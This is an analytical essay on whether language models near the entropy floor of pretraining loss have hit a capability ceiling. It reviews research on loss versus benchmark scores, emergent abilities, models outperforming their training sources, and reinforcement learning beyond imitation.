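Premise 3 is true only if models with the same loss perform about equally well and performance levels off as the loss nears the floor. Even if loss predicted scores perfectly, premise 3 would be false if scores rose steeply as the loss approached the floor, because a model near the floor could still improve a lot.

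The loss that matters for a test question is the loss on its correct answer:

probability of writing the answer = e^(−total loss on the answer's tokens)

A model with a total loss of 0.7 nats on an answer writes that answer about half the time. Pretraining loss is an average over every token in the training text, and Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that it need not move together with the loss on answers. Predicting scores from pretraining loss therefore requires a stable relation between pretraining loss and the loss on answers, and another between the loss on answers and the score.

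### Equal loss, equal scores

Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, using the same mixture of English and Chinese text, tokenizer and architecture. They tested three of the models (1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters) on 12 tasks about every 43 billion tokens during training. When they plotted score against loss, the points from all three models fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for a long time scored about the same as a large model trained briefly if they had the same loss.

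Loss tracked scores most closely on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a described event. The rank correlation on both was −0.996, where −1 would mean that every fall in loss came with a rise in score. Losses and scores read from the published charts of Meta's LLaMA models, which have 7 to 65 billion parameters, also lay mostly on one curve. The exception was the largest model, which early in its training scored lower than smaller models with the same loss.

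Du and colleagues found that scores on four tasks stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats per token, then began to climb. The tasks were MMLU (four-option exam questions from high-school to professional level), its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, the GSM8K math word problems, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. None of the 28 smaller models they trained separately, on at most 500 billion tokens, scored clearly above chance on any of the four. They propose calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

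This is the best evidence for the link, and it also counts against premise 3. A developer who had watched the MMLU score stay at 25% while the loss fell towards 2.2 would have concluded that further reductions were useless, and would have been wrong. Du and colleagues combine their threshold with a scaling law to give the model size at which an ability appears, for a fixed amount of training text:

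N = N₀ × (threshold − fitted floor)^(−1/α)

With Chinchilla's size exponent of 0.34, an ability whose threshold lies 0.1 nats above the floor needs a model about 7.7 times larger than one whose threshold lies 0.2 nats above it. For a threshold 0.02 nats above the floor, the model must be about 870 times larger than for the 0.2-nat threshold. Abilities with thresholds close to the floor may therefore exist but be out of reach, and those with thresholds below the fitted floor would never appear in that family of models. Du and colleagues add that new thresholds are not guaranteed at larger scales.

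*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) extends the equal-loss result to models trained with different strategies for stretching a limited supply of text. Average accuracy on five tasks followed a single curve when plotted against loss on held-out text, whatever the strategy or model size. A second group of tasks, including GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval, was too hard for these models, so the study measured loss on the correct answers instead of accuracy. Those losses also fell on one curve, but because this relates one loss to another, it shows less about how often a model gets the right answer.

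### Predicting scores from compute

A team at Apple left loss out of the prediction. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters, trained on up to 350 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, they fitted a simple law on each of 12 tasks:

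−ln Q = A / C^α

Here Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for the task. On multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that random guessing counts as 0. The law gives an S-shaped curve. With an exponent of 0.3, chosen here for illustration, a model that scores 6% would score 25% with ten times the compute, then 50%, 71%, 84% and 92% after successive tenfold increases.

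Krajewski and colleagues fitted the law to their lower-compute runs and used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, and by 5.6 on GSM8K, the worst case. They also tried predicting the loss on the answers first and then converting it into accuracy. In that comparison, the two-step method was off by more than 4 points on average and the direct law by 1.5. They attribute the difference to errors adding up over the two steps.

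Unlike the Chinchilla formula, the direct law has no floor and lets accuracy rise to 100%. Krajewski and colleagues assumed this form because 100% is the highest possible score, so the law doesn't show that capability has no limit. They note that mislabelled or ambiguous questions can keep even a perfect model below 100%, and they offer a version of the law with a lower maximum.

They also found that the results depended on the training text. Models trained only on C4, a collection of web pages, followed the law on eight tasks but scored no better than chance on code and mathematics.

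Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied models that many developers released between 2022 and 2026. They used scores for about 5,000 existing models and tested about 2,000 more. Most of these models had received further training after pretraining. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated a capability boundary, the score that only 2% of models exceed.

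On four of six tests, a boundary fitted to one period's models also fit the next period's, with the share of newer models above it within 2 percentage points of the expected share. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, newer models kept exceeding the old boundary. On the sixth test, which measures instruction following, the boundary drifted less.

| Boundary for 13-billion-parameter models | Earliest models | Latest models |
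|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 15% | 52% |

At a fixed size, the best models went from solving almost no hard competition problems to solving almost all of them, while still scoring well below the larger models on a test of broad knowledge. Zhang and colleagues did not record pretraining losses, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the improvement came with a lower loss. But they found that base models scored close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro and far below it on MATH, which suggests that much of the gain in mathematics came from training after pretraining. Pretraining loss would not reflect that part of the gain.

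### Better performance at the same loss

The cleanest test of the link between loss and task performance uses text whose entropy is known. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) generated three kinds of artificial text from known probabilities, so they could calculate each entropy floor exactly. They used a random grammar, a hidden Markov model (a chain of hidden states that each emit words), and OPT, an existing language model. The floors were 3.196, 3.758 and 1.865 nats per token, respectively. Their models predicted a missing word from the words on both sides, which changes the context but not how the floor is defined.

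To measure what the models had learned, the team froze each one and trained a simple classifier on its internal activity. One task, for example, was to identify a grammatical category that the generating program had used but left out of the text. Classifiers trained on larger models were more accurate by 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 percentage points on the three kinds of text, although the models' loss was almost the same. Accuracy also kept improving with longer training after the loss had stopped falling.

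The team then compared three models of the random-grammar text, all with nearly the same loss. The first was trained normally, and the second was trained in a way designed to make it less useful for the later tasks while keeping its loss low. The third was a lookup table of the true probabilities.

| Model | Loss (floor 3.196) | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
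| Damaging training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The only model exactly at the floor had the worst accuracy on both tasks. Perfect prediction of the text was evidently less useful to the classifier than the internal structure a model develops in ordinary training.

Liu and colleagues explain the gains after convergence by the randomness of training. At the floor, the average push on the parameters is zero, but each batch of text still pushes them a little because individual words remain unpredictable. Many settings of the parameters give the same minimal loss, and the team proved, under some assumptions, that these random pushes move the parameters towards "flat" settings, where small changes raise the loss least. Flatter models gave better classifiers. On this evidence, training at the floor can still improve a model's internal structure but not its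 predictions, so the strongest version of the ceiling argument, that such a model can't learn anything from its remaining loss, is only partly right.

These results have a narrow reach because the artificial texts are far simpler than real ones and the largest models had only 730 million parameters. Two models that assign the same probabilities to every text would also write the same text, so the differences matter only if someone trains the models further. Du and colleagues object that the effect appears near the minimum loss, and large language models are far from it. A defender of the ceiling argument can't make this objection, because premise 2 is that current models are near the floor, where Liu and colleagues found loss least informative.

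Smaller mismatches between loss and performance also appear on real text, at losses well above the floor. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters from growing large, in five groups of models. Lower loss usually went with better performance after further training, but in three of the groups some models did worse than others with higher loss, and the weight decay that gave the lowest loss did not always give the best performance. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026), a wide model with 64 layers had a clearly lower training loss than a narrow one with 256 layers, yet did slightly worse on tasks. These differences are modest, and neither study suggests that developers could ignore loss.

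### Tasks that do not follow the curve

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, which had reported that average error over many tasks follows loss closely. The paper plotted each task separately, and performance on only 18 tasks (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, were too noisy to extrapolate, showed no trend, or stayed flat before a sudden jump.

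The choice of text for measuring loss also mattered. On HellaSwag, models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama, another large collection, followed the same curve of accuracy against loss when the researchers measured all the models' loss on C4. When they measured it on computer code instead, the C4 models seemed far better than RedPajama models with the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, measuring loss on code instead of C4 reversed which training collection looked better.

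Some of the irregularity comes from the experiments rather than the models. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in a second group of models, which covered only a narrow range of losses, but it did show one in Gadre and colleagues' data, which covered a wider range. CommonsenseQA showed a clean trend in the second group and an up-and-down pattern in the first, where the test had fewer answer choices. The 39% therefore applies to one set of models and tests, and better measurement might raise it. Lourie and colleagues make the same point, comparing the field today to the time before researchers had learned to train neural networks reliably.

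Averaging over tasks hides much of the noise. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) notes that scores on single tasks vary considerably from one saved version of a model to the next, especially for small models. It cites earlier studies in which averages over tasks were more predictable than many single-task scores, and loss on the answers was often a more reliable measure. An average can be smooth even when many of its tasks are irregular, which partly reconciles the findings of Lourie and colleagues with the studies that found a close link.

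Performance on a task can temporarily worsen while loss improves. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, tracked models from the Pythia family on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". The 160-million-parameter model's loss on ordinary text fell steadily from 3.73 at training step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. But at step 2,000 it ranked the right name above the wrong one only 31.7% of the time, which is below chance, before recovering and eventually getting nearly all of them right. Nine other training runs of the same size showed the same dip. Parts of the model that copy the repeated name developed before the part that suppresses it. The dip is temporary and occurs early in training, so it is weak evidence about mature models.

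### Gaps between kinds of text

An average loss also combines kinds of text that improve at different rates. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 models, 85 on each of three text collections, with compute budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. They fitted the ratio of two losses as a power of compute:

loss on one kind of text / loss on another = γ × compute^Δ

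If Δ is negative, the gap closes as compute grows, and if it is positive, the gap widens.

The gaps between subjects in MMLU mostly closed. In models trained on CommonPile, which contains a lot of academic writing, the humanities started 29% behind science and mathematics, but every subject ended within 5% of them. In models trained on filtered web pages, the humanities went from 21% behind to 12%.

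The gap between American and Canadian English narrowed as compute increased, while the gap for Singaporean English hardly changed and the gaps for Nigerian and Sri Lankan English widened. In the CommonPile models, Nigerian and Singaporean English began within one percentage point of each other, but at the largest budget they were about 5% and 2% behind American English, respectively. The models improved faster on varieties from countries with more English speakers online.

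Held and colleagues also separated the effects of model size and data. With the amount of training text fixed, larger models changed the gaps between regions. With a small model of fixed size, more training text improved all regions together without changing the gaps. Two models could therefore reach the same average loss, one by being larger and the other by training longer, and still differ on particular kinds of text. The regional differences are only a few percent, so the equal-loss result still holds approximately.

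### Jumps and plateaus that come from scoring

The relationship between loss and task performance is nonlinear partly because of how tests turn probabilities into scores. In a typical multiple-choice test, a question counts as right if the model gives the correct option a higher probability than any other. The table shows how the probabilities and score for one question change as a hypothetical model improves.

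| Probability of correct option | Loss (nats) | Probability of strongest rival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.30 | wrong |
| 0.28 | 1.27 | 0.30 | wrong |
| 0.32 | 1.14 | 0.28 | right |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.05 | right |

The first fall in loss, of 0.34 nats, leaves the answer wrong. The second, of only 0.13 nats, makes it right. The last and largest, of 1.03 nats, doesn't change the score. Accuracy on the whole test jumps if many questions switch from wrong to right at about the same loss, and rises smoothly if they switch at different losses.

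Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that emergent abilities come from researchers' choice of all-or-nothing scores, not from a sudden change in the models. To test this, Du and colleagues used two measures that can change gradually. The average probability of the correct option on MMLU and C-Eval also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities, improved before the threshold, but only down to 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of four options a probability of one quarter. So the early improvement came from the models learning to guess evenly, and all-or-nothing scoring did not cause the jump in performance.

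Held and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the same test, blaming much of the erratic behaviour on how researchers present the questions. When models answered with a letter, compute explained only 28% of the variation in their loss on MMLU answers. When they had to predict the text of the option, compute explained 68%, but the best accuracy fell from 82.0% to 57.7%. Showing the lettered options and scoring the letter together with the text raised accuracy to 81.3%, with compute explaining 61% of the variation. With that format, a single S-shaped curve connected loss to accuracy, including for models from other developers. But a model can get better at predicting the wording of an option without knowing which option is right, so a smooth loss does not rule out a sudden gain in knowledge. The curve also relates accuracy to the loss on MMLU answers, so it supports the second of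 the two relations, from answer loss to scores. It does not show how well the average pretraining loss predicts the loss on those answers.

A model with lower loss can even be less accurate. Suppose a test has ten questions with two options each. A cautious model gives the correct option a probability of 0.6 every time, so it gets all ten right with an average loss of 0.51 nats. A confident model gives the correct option 0.99 on nine questions and 0.01 on the tenth. It gets nine right, and its average loss is lower, at 0.47. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) analyse this trade-off in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* and conclude that perplexity does not always favour the more accurate model. They also prove that, under certain conditions, if a model predicts some text accurately and confidently, there must also be text that it predicts wrongly but with very low perplexity.

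*Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) measured the same mismatch in trained models compressed to make them smaller. The correlation between perplexity and accuracy was 0.77 on HellaSwag and only 0.20 on BoolQ. Compression can raise perplexity by making every answer option less probable, but accuracy stays the same if the order of the options doesn't change.

### Maximum scores and incomparable losses

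A test has a maximum score, which is unrelated to the entropy of text. Zhang and colleagues' boundary of 94% on the hardest level of MATH leaves later models at most 6 points to gain, however much better they become at mathematics. Scores flatten near the maximum because the test can no longer measure improvement, so a plot of score against loss can suggest that lower loss no longer helps, even though a harder test would still separate the models.

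Loss values depend on the text and the tokenizer, so another developer can't assume that the same abilities will appear at Du and colleagues' threshold of 2.2 nats per token. Du and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest measuring all models on one public text and correcting for their vocabularies.

Converting loss to bits per byte removes the effect of the tokenizer but not the effect of the mix of text. A lower loss on a subject also doesn't mean that the subject is easier for people. Among Held and colleagues' models trained on one web-based collection, the smallest had a loss on MMLU answers of 2.45 in science and mathematics and 3.16 in the humanities, while the largest had losses of 1.56 and 1.61.

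### Two inferences that fail

A developer may find that loss has hardly changed over two generations of models. To conclude that the models' abilities have hardly changed either, the developer would need to know that the training recipe stayed the same, that neither model crossed a threshold, and that the tests could still detect an improvement. A difference in training text alone can determine whether a model scores at chance on mathematics. Premise 3's inference from flat loss to flat capability is therefore unreliable even when the loss measurements are correct.

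It is no safer to assume that reducing loss by another 0.02 nats will bring a large gain. That claim requires evidence that the score on a specific task rises steeply over that range. Lourie and colleagues found no predictable trend on most of the tasks they examined, and a score near its maximum can't rise much however far the loss falls. Held and colleagues say it is unclear whether new abilities become rarer at low loss, which would leave only marginal gains in usefulness.

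Within one recipe, the evidence supports a modest expectation that a lower loss will raise the average score over many tasks, but it doesn't show how large the rise will be near the floor. Among the studies that compared scores at matched losses on real text, the largest model that any team trained itself had 32 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion. Liu and colleagues reached the floor, but with artificial text and much smaller models. Premise 3 is about the last stretch of the curve for large models on real text, and nobody has published a controlled measurement of that stretch.

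## What a perfect predictor of human text could do

Suppose a model reaches the entropy floor, so that its probabilities match the true ones in every context found in human writing. If premise 3 is right, this perfect predictor has reached the limit of capability, and a model whose loss is close to the floor is already close to that limit.

### The case for a ceiling

A model writes by sampling, picking each next token at random according to its own probabilities. If one in five written answers to a question are wrong, one in five of a perfect predictor's answers will be wrong too.

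A common argument holds that a model can't get smarter than the smartest people who wrote its training text. AGI Friday's newsletter post *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* rejects this argument. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved a version of it in *Transcendence*. In their setting, several experts answer the same kinds of question, and the training data includes each question with the answer of one expert chosen at random. The model with the lowest possible loss gives each answer the average of the probabilities the experts give it. Its expected score is therefore the average of the experts' scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's. If three experts are right 90%, 60% and 30% of the time, the model's sampled answers are right 60% of the time.

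Real text often shows what kind of person is writing, so a model can do better than this average. If a page opens like a specialist's article, a perfect predictor continues it with a specialist's accuracy. If a doctor writes only about medicine and a lawyer only about law, the model matches each on their own subject and outperforms either of them across both fields. But on any one subject it is only as good as its best matching source. Given the opening of a paper that claims to prove an unproved conjecture, it would usually write a faulty proof, because such papers usually contain one.

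### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects this kind of ceiling in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), arguing that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it did. His simplest example is a list, which probably exists somewhere on the internet, where each line gives the product of two primes and then the primes.

Someone can make a list of products and their prime factors by choosing pairs of primes and multiplying them. A predictor reading the list sees each product first and has to find the primes. This is easy for 10,403, which is 101 × 103, but no known method lets an ordinary computer factor the product of two well-chosen 300-digit primes in a reasonable time. The product determines the primes, so if the smaller one always comes first, their entropy given the product is zero. A model that can't factor such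 a product has a loss of nearly 1,000 bits on the first prime, and factoring the product would eliminate all of it.

Predicting the murderer's name on the last page of a detective novel is a milder case. The author chose the murderer and then planted the clues, while the predictor has to infer the murderer from the clues. If the clues are conclusive, the name has zero entropy, and a perfect predictor identifies the murderer with certainty. If they aren't, it might give the butler a probability of 70%, and no reasoning could improve on that. It could also improve its guess without using the clues, by knowing that authors in this genre like to pick an unlikely suspect.

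Yudkowsky also mentions the results sections of scientific papers. Suppose a paper describes a drug trial with 400 patients and then reports how many recovered, a number the author copied from the trial records. If the drug's true recovery rate is 53%, luck typically moves the count by about 10 patients either way, and this luck is part of the entropy. Whether uncertainty about the recovery rate itself is also part of the entropy depends on how we define the true probabilities. If they are the frequencies we would see by running the same trial many times in the same world, a perfect predictor's forecast would reflect the true recovery rate before anyone has run the trial. If they are the best probabilities anyone could infer from everything already written, its forecast would reflect only what the existing evidence implies.

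The floor is lower under the first definition, but a model couldn't reach it through any amount of training on existing text, because the text doesn't contain the necessary information. A predictor that reached the floor under the second definition could still do remarkable science, since it would draw every conclusion that the published literature supports.

| Text | How the writer knew the answer | What the predictor needs | Entropy that remains |
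|---|---|---|---|
| Product, then its prime factors | Chose the primes first | Factoring | None |
| Last page of a detective novel | Chose the murderer first | Deduction, or knowledge of the genre | None if the clues are conclusive |
| Table of trial results | Ran the trial | Knowledge of how the drug acts | Luck, and whatever the text and evidence leave open |

These cases are compatible with the proof by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, but they change what the proof implies. An "expert" in the proof is any process that produces answers to questions. The process that produced the list of primes always gives the right factors because it started with them. So if someone typed a new 600-digit product in the format of the list, a perfect predictor would continue with its factors, which no human author could work out from the product. Sampled answers can be no better than those of the best process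 that produced the text, which may include a computer or a laboratory as well as an author.

Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to mistakes. A model trained on human text has to predict which errors people will make, and he compares it to an actress who knows someone well enough to play their errors without being as error-prone herself. Text sampled from the model still contains the errors, just as the actress still speaks them. Predicting an error also doesn't always require knowing the right answer. A pupil who forgets to carry writes that 27 + 35 is 52, and a model could predict the 52 by following the same faulty rule, without being able to add correctly.

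People also dispute whether any real model could get near this limit. *Quick thoughts on language models*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that the limit of next-token prediction is far above human ability but doubts that scaling current methods will come close to it. In the comments under Yudkowsky's post, one of its defenders concedes that the lowest possible loss reveals little about what a particular system can achieve. The defender reads the argument more narrowly, as a claim that next-token prediction keeps rewarding greater ability after a model reaches human level. The prime-factor example supports that reading, though it doesn't show that training can produce the ability it rewards.

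A model's loss can be near the entropy floor even if its abilities are far from those of a perfect predictor, because rare tokens add little to average loss. This is a problem for premise 3. Suppose one line of large prime factors turns up in every 10 billion tokens. A model that predicts everything else perfectly but can't factor is then about 0.0000001 bits per token above the floor. Guessing evenly among six suspects at the end of a 100,000-token novel, when the clues are conclusive, adds only 0.000018 nats per token to a model's loss on the book.

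### Uncertain wording and uncertain correctness

Entropy also combines harmless variation among correct outputs with uncertainty about whether the output is correct. Suppose the free choices in a 1,000-token program, such as its variable names and layout, amount to 0.3 nats per token. The total is 300 nats, or about 10¹³⁰ equally likely programs. If all of them pass the tests, a perfect predictor has a loss of 0.3 nats per token and never writes a faulty program.

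In general, the entropy of an answer splits into two parts:

entropy of the answer = entropy of its meaning + average entropy of its wording, given the meaning

Two hypothetical groups of writers answer a question that has one right answer and one common wrong one. In group A, 90% of the writers are right, and each answer has ten equally common phrasings. In group B, half are right, and each answer has seven equally common phrasings.

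| Group | Right | Entropy of meaning (nats) | Entropy of wording (nats) | Total (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.33 | 2.30 | 2.63 |
| B | 50% | 0.69 | 1.95 | 2.64 |

The two totals are almost equal, so we can infer almost nothing from the entropy floor about how often a perfect predictor of each group would be right. Most of the loss at the floor comes from uncertainty about phrasing, which doesn't make answers less accurate.

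### Majumdar's reliability ceiling

In symbols, Majumdar's reliability ceiling, the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the prompt removes, is

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y) = 1 − H(Y|X) / H(Y)

X is the prompt, Y is the target output, H(Y) and H(Y|X) are the uncertainty about the output before and after seeing the prompt, and I(X;Y) is the difference. Majumdar divides the remaining uncertainty into a resolvable part, which more information could remove, and a subjective part, which depends on taste or culture and has no fixed answer. This gives three kinds of task.

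| Kind of task | Examples | Ceiling with the prompt alone | Ceiling with all the information that exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully verifiable | Arithmetic, formal proofs, fully specified code | 1 | 1 |
| Ideally verifiable | Factual questions, medical diagnosis, loosely specified code | Below 1 | 1 |
| Unverifiable | Creative writing, open-ended advice | Below 1 | Below 1 |

For example, suppose an output carries 10 bits of uncertainty. The prompt removes 6 of them, the user's files could remove another 3, and the last bit is a matter of taste. The ceiling is 0.6 with the prompt alone and 0.9 if the model also has the files. Nothing raises it further. Code belongs in the top row only if Y is the program's behaviour rather than its exact tokens.

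For the theorem that no model can exceed R*, Majumdar assumes that the model's internal state depends only on the prompt and on randomness that is independent of the missing information, and that the output depends only on that internal state.

This assumption suits private information, such as a company's files, better than general knowledge. Majumdar lists missing world knowledge among the things that lower the ceiling for factual questions. But a pretrained model was trained on text about many of those facts, so its parameters contain information that is missing from the prompt, and the prompt alone doesn't set the limit for such questions.

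The reliability ceiling is also a share of information, not a success rate. In a yes-or-no task, both answers might be equally common overall while each prompt makes one of them 90% likely. Seeing the prompt then reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47, so the ceiling is 0.53, but a model that always gives the likelier answer is right 90% of the time. A perfect predictor that samples its answers is right only 82% of the time, and its answers share 0.32 bits of information with the right ones. A model at the entropy floor can therefore fall short of the ceiling, depending on how it chooses its answers.

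A high ceiling doesn't make a task feasible. Factoring has a ceiling of 1, and Majumdar notes that an output may be intractable to compute even when the prompt fully determines it.

The ceiling can't be observed directly, so he looked for signs of it in published test scores. On most writing tests, the leading models' scores were bunched well below the maximum, while on every mathematics test with bunched scores, the top scores were close to perfect. Differences in taste that can't be resolved would produce this pattern, but so would judges who rarely give full marks for writing.

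### Models that outperform their sources

Most systems have a setting called temperature, which sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities before it picks a token. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities don't change, and near 0 the model almost always picks the most likely token.

Suppose players at a certain level choose the best move in a position 40% of the time and each of six worse moves 10% of the time. A perfect predictor of these players plays the best move 40% of the time at temperature 1 and essentially every time near temperature 0. Choosing the likeliest move works like a vote among the players, and the best move wins because their mistakes are split among the other six. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues proved that a model sampled at a lower temperature can outperform the best expert in its data whenever always choosing the likeliest answer would.

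They tested this on chess models with 50 million parameters. Each model trained only on games from Lichess, a free chess website, between players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data was the plain text of the games, without the board, the rules or the players' ratings. The researchers rated each model by having it play 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

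At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. This contradicts the prediction in the blog post *On AI Scaling* that a model trained on games at one rating will approach that rating. The improvement required no reduction in loss, because temperature is set after training. Low temperature makes the models much worse at predicting human moves, because they give almost no probability to the many less common moves that people also play.

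The researchers compared the moves that the model capped at 1000 made at a temperature of 0.001 with those it would have made at 1 in the same positions. Lowering the temperature raised the share that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The average chance of winning rose by only 2.15 percentage points per move, but in some positions it rose by more than 5. A few critical moves accounted for much of the improvement.

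The model trained on games capped at 1500 did not play better than the players it learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because its training games were less varied. They measured how much players' choices varied in common positions and found the most variety in the games capped at 1000 and the least in those capped at 1500. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on three models, and most middle-game positions were too rare to measure. A model of this size that plays without seeing the board might also be unable to get much above 1500, whatever games it learns from.

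The effect fails when many people make the same error. If 45% of players make the same blunder and only 30% find the best move, sampling at temperature 1 finds the best move 30% of the time, while always choosing the most likely move never does. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) lists uncorrelated errors as a condition for the effect, along with test questions that could have appeared in the training data. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that are beyond every human expert.

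A model can also outperform the typical writer it imitates if something can check its answers. If one human attempt in a hundred solves a problem, a perfect predictor will produce at least one solution in 300 attempts about 95% of the time, and a test suite or proof checker can pick it out. Majumdar cites experiments on mathematics and programming tests in which the share of problems with at least one correct attempt kept growing with more attempts, while the accuracy of the majority answer leveled off. Repeated sampling therefore helps much more with a checker than without one, even with no further training.

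### People and models at next-token prediction

Language models from a few years ago predicted text better than people do, even though they wrote much worse, so loss doesn't measure ability in general. For *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) built an online game in which 60 people made 18,530 guesses at the next token of web pages. The average player was right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same pages, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every player. Practice seemed to help little, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses scored between 26% and 32%.

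Part of the gap arises because players had to guess tokens, which are often fragments of words. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole words. Shlegeris and colleagues also estimated human perplexity by showing 54 people pairs of possible next tokens, one real and one generated by a model, and asking how likely each was to be the real one. People did worse than GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters. This estimate is less secure because it covers only 120 tokens and penalises people who are bad at stating probabilities, whatever they know about language.

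GPT-2 writes less coherently than people, so good prediction and good writing are different skills. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor has to spread its probability over all the plausible ones. Predicting web text also benefits from knowing a huge number of facts about names, products and places, which a person doesn't need to write well.

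Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, reach a similar conclusion from studies of reading. People read predictable words faster, and for years the models with the lowest loss also best predicted how long readers spent on each word. From about 2022, models with lower loss fit human reading times worse, because they predicted upcoming words much better than readers did.

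Oh and Linzen attribute the reversal to memory. By age 12, an English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words, while Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion. A model has probably stored the fact that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo, which many readers don't know. Models also keep an almost perfect record of the text in their context. When a passage repeats, they give its words probabilities close to 1, while people in the same experiments predicted the repeated words much less accurately.

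These comparisons make human loss a poor marker of human-level ability, since small models achieved lower loss than people while remaining far worse writers. They also weaken the most optimistic reading of Yudkowsky's argument, because a task that would require great intelligence from a person may require mostly memory from a model. A model can then keep lowering its loss by memorizing more names and phrases without getting much better at deduction. Memory doesn't help with predicting the prime factors of a new 600-digit number, but such text is very rare.

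## Why reinforcement learning is not bounded by the entropy of text

Premise 4 of the ceiling argument is that language models become more capable only by lowering their pretraining loss. Reinforcement learning (RL) is the main candidate for another way to make them more capable. The model writes answers, a checker gives each one a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. The checker may run tests on code or compare the answer with a known solution.

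### The two objectives

For a given context, let P(x) be the probability that a person writes x, Q(x) the probability that the model writes it, and r(x) the reward for it. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, set out the two training objectives side by side. In this notation they are:

pretraining: maximise Σ P(x) log Q(x)

reinforcement learning: maximise Σ Q(x) r(x)

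The pretraining objective is the negative of the loss, so its maximum is minus the entropy of P, which the model reaches when Q equals P. The RL objective does not contain P, so the entropy of human text does not limit it. Its maximum is the reward for the best answer, which the model reaches by always giving that answer.

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the base model, partly to keep the model's language fluent. They maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model, where β sets the penalty's strength. The best solution multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. This solution depends on the base model, but the entropy of text still does not appear in it.

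### A better model that predicts worse

Suppose people answer a question correctly 10% of the time. A perfect predictor of their answers is also right 10% of the time. If all wrong answers count as one outcome, its loss is the entropy, 0.1 × ln 10 + 0.9 × ln (1/0.9), or 0.33 nats.

Suppose a developer now trains this model with a checker that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, until the model is right 99% of the time. Its loss on the human answers becomes 0.1 × ln (1/0.99) + 0.9 × ln (1/0.01), or about 4.1 nats. The training makes the model nearly ten times as likely to be right but raises its loss more than twelvefold.

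Pretraining and RL conflict in how they push the model's score for the right answer, on average. Pretraining pushes the score by the human probability of that answer minus the model's probability. RL pushes it by the model's probability times the amount by which the answer's reward exceeds the model's average reward.

| Model is right | Loss on human answers (nats) | Pretraining push towards the right answer | RL push towards the right answer |
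|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.33 | 0 | +0.09 |
| 50% | 0.69 | −0.40 | +0.25 |
| 90% | 2.08 | −0.80 | +0.09 |
| 99% | 4.15 | −0.89 | +0.01 |

At the floor, more pretraining can't improve the model's answers to this question, but RL can. Returning to pretraining on the human answers would bring the model back down to 10%. RL lowers the model's policy entropy, which measures how spread out its own answers are, from 0.33 nats to 0.06. This doesn't contradict any theorem, because the floor limits the loss on human text, not the spread of the model's answers.

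With the penalty, the best solution is right 99% of the time at β = 0.147 but only 45% of the time at β = 0.5.

Imitating text and answering correctly conflict only where the model has to use the same probabilities for both. A model could in principle imitate a forum thread when its context looks like one and answer correctly when a user asks it directly, so its loss on forum threads need not rise.

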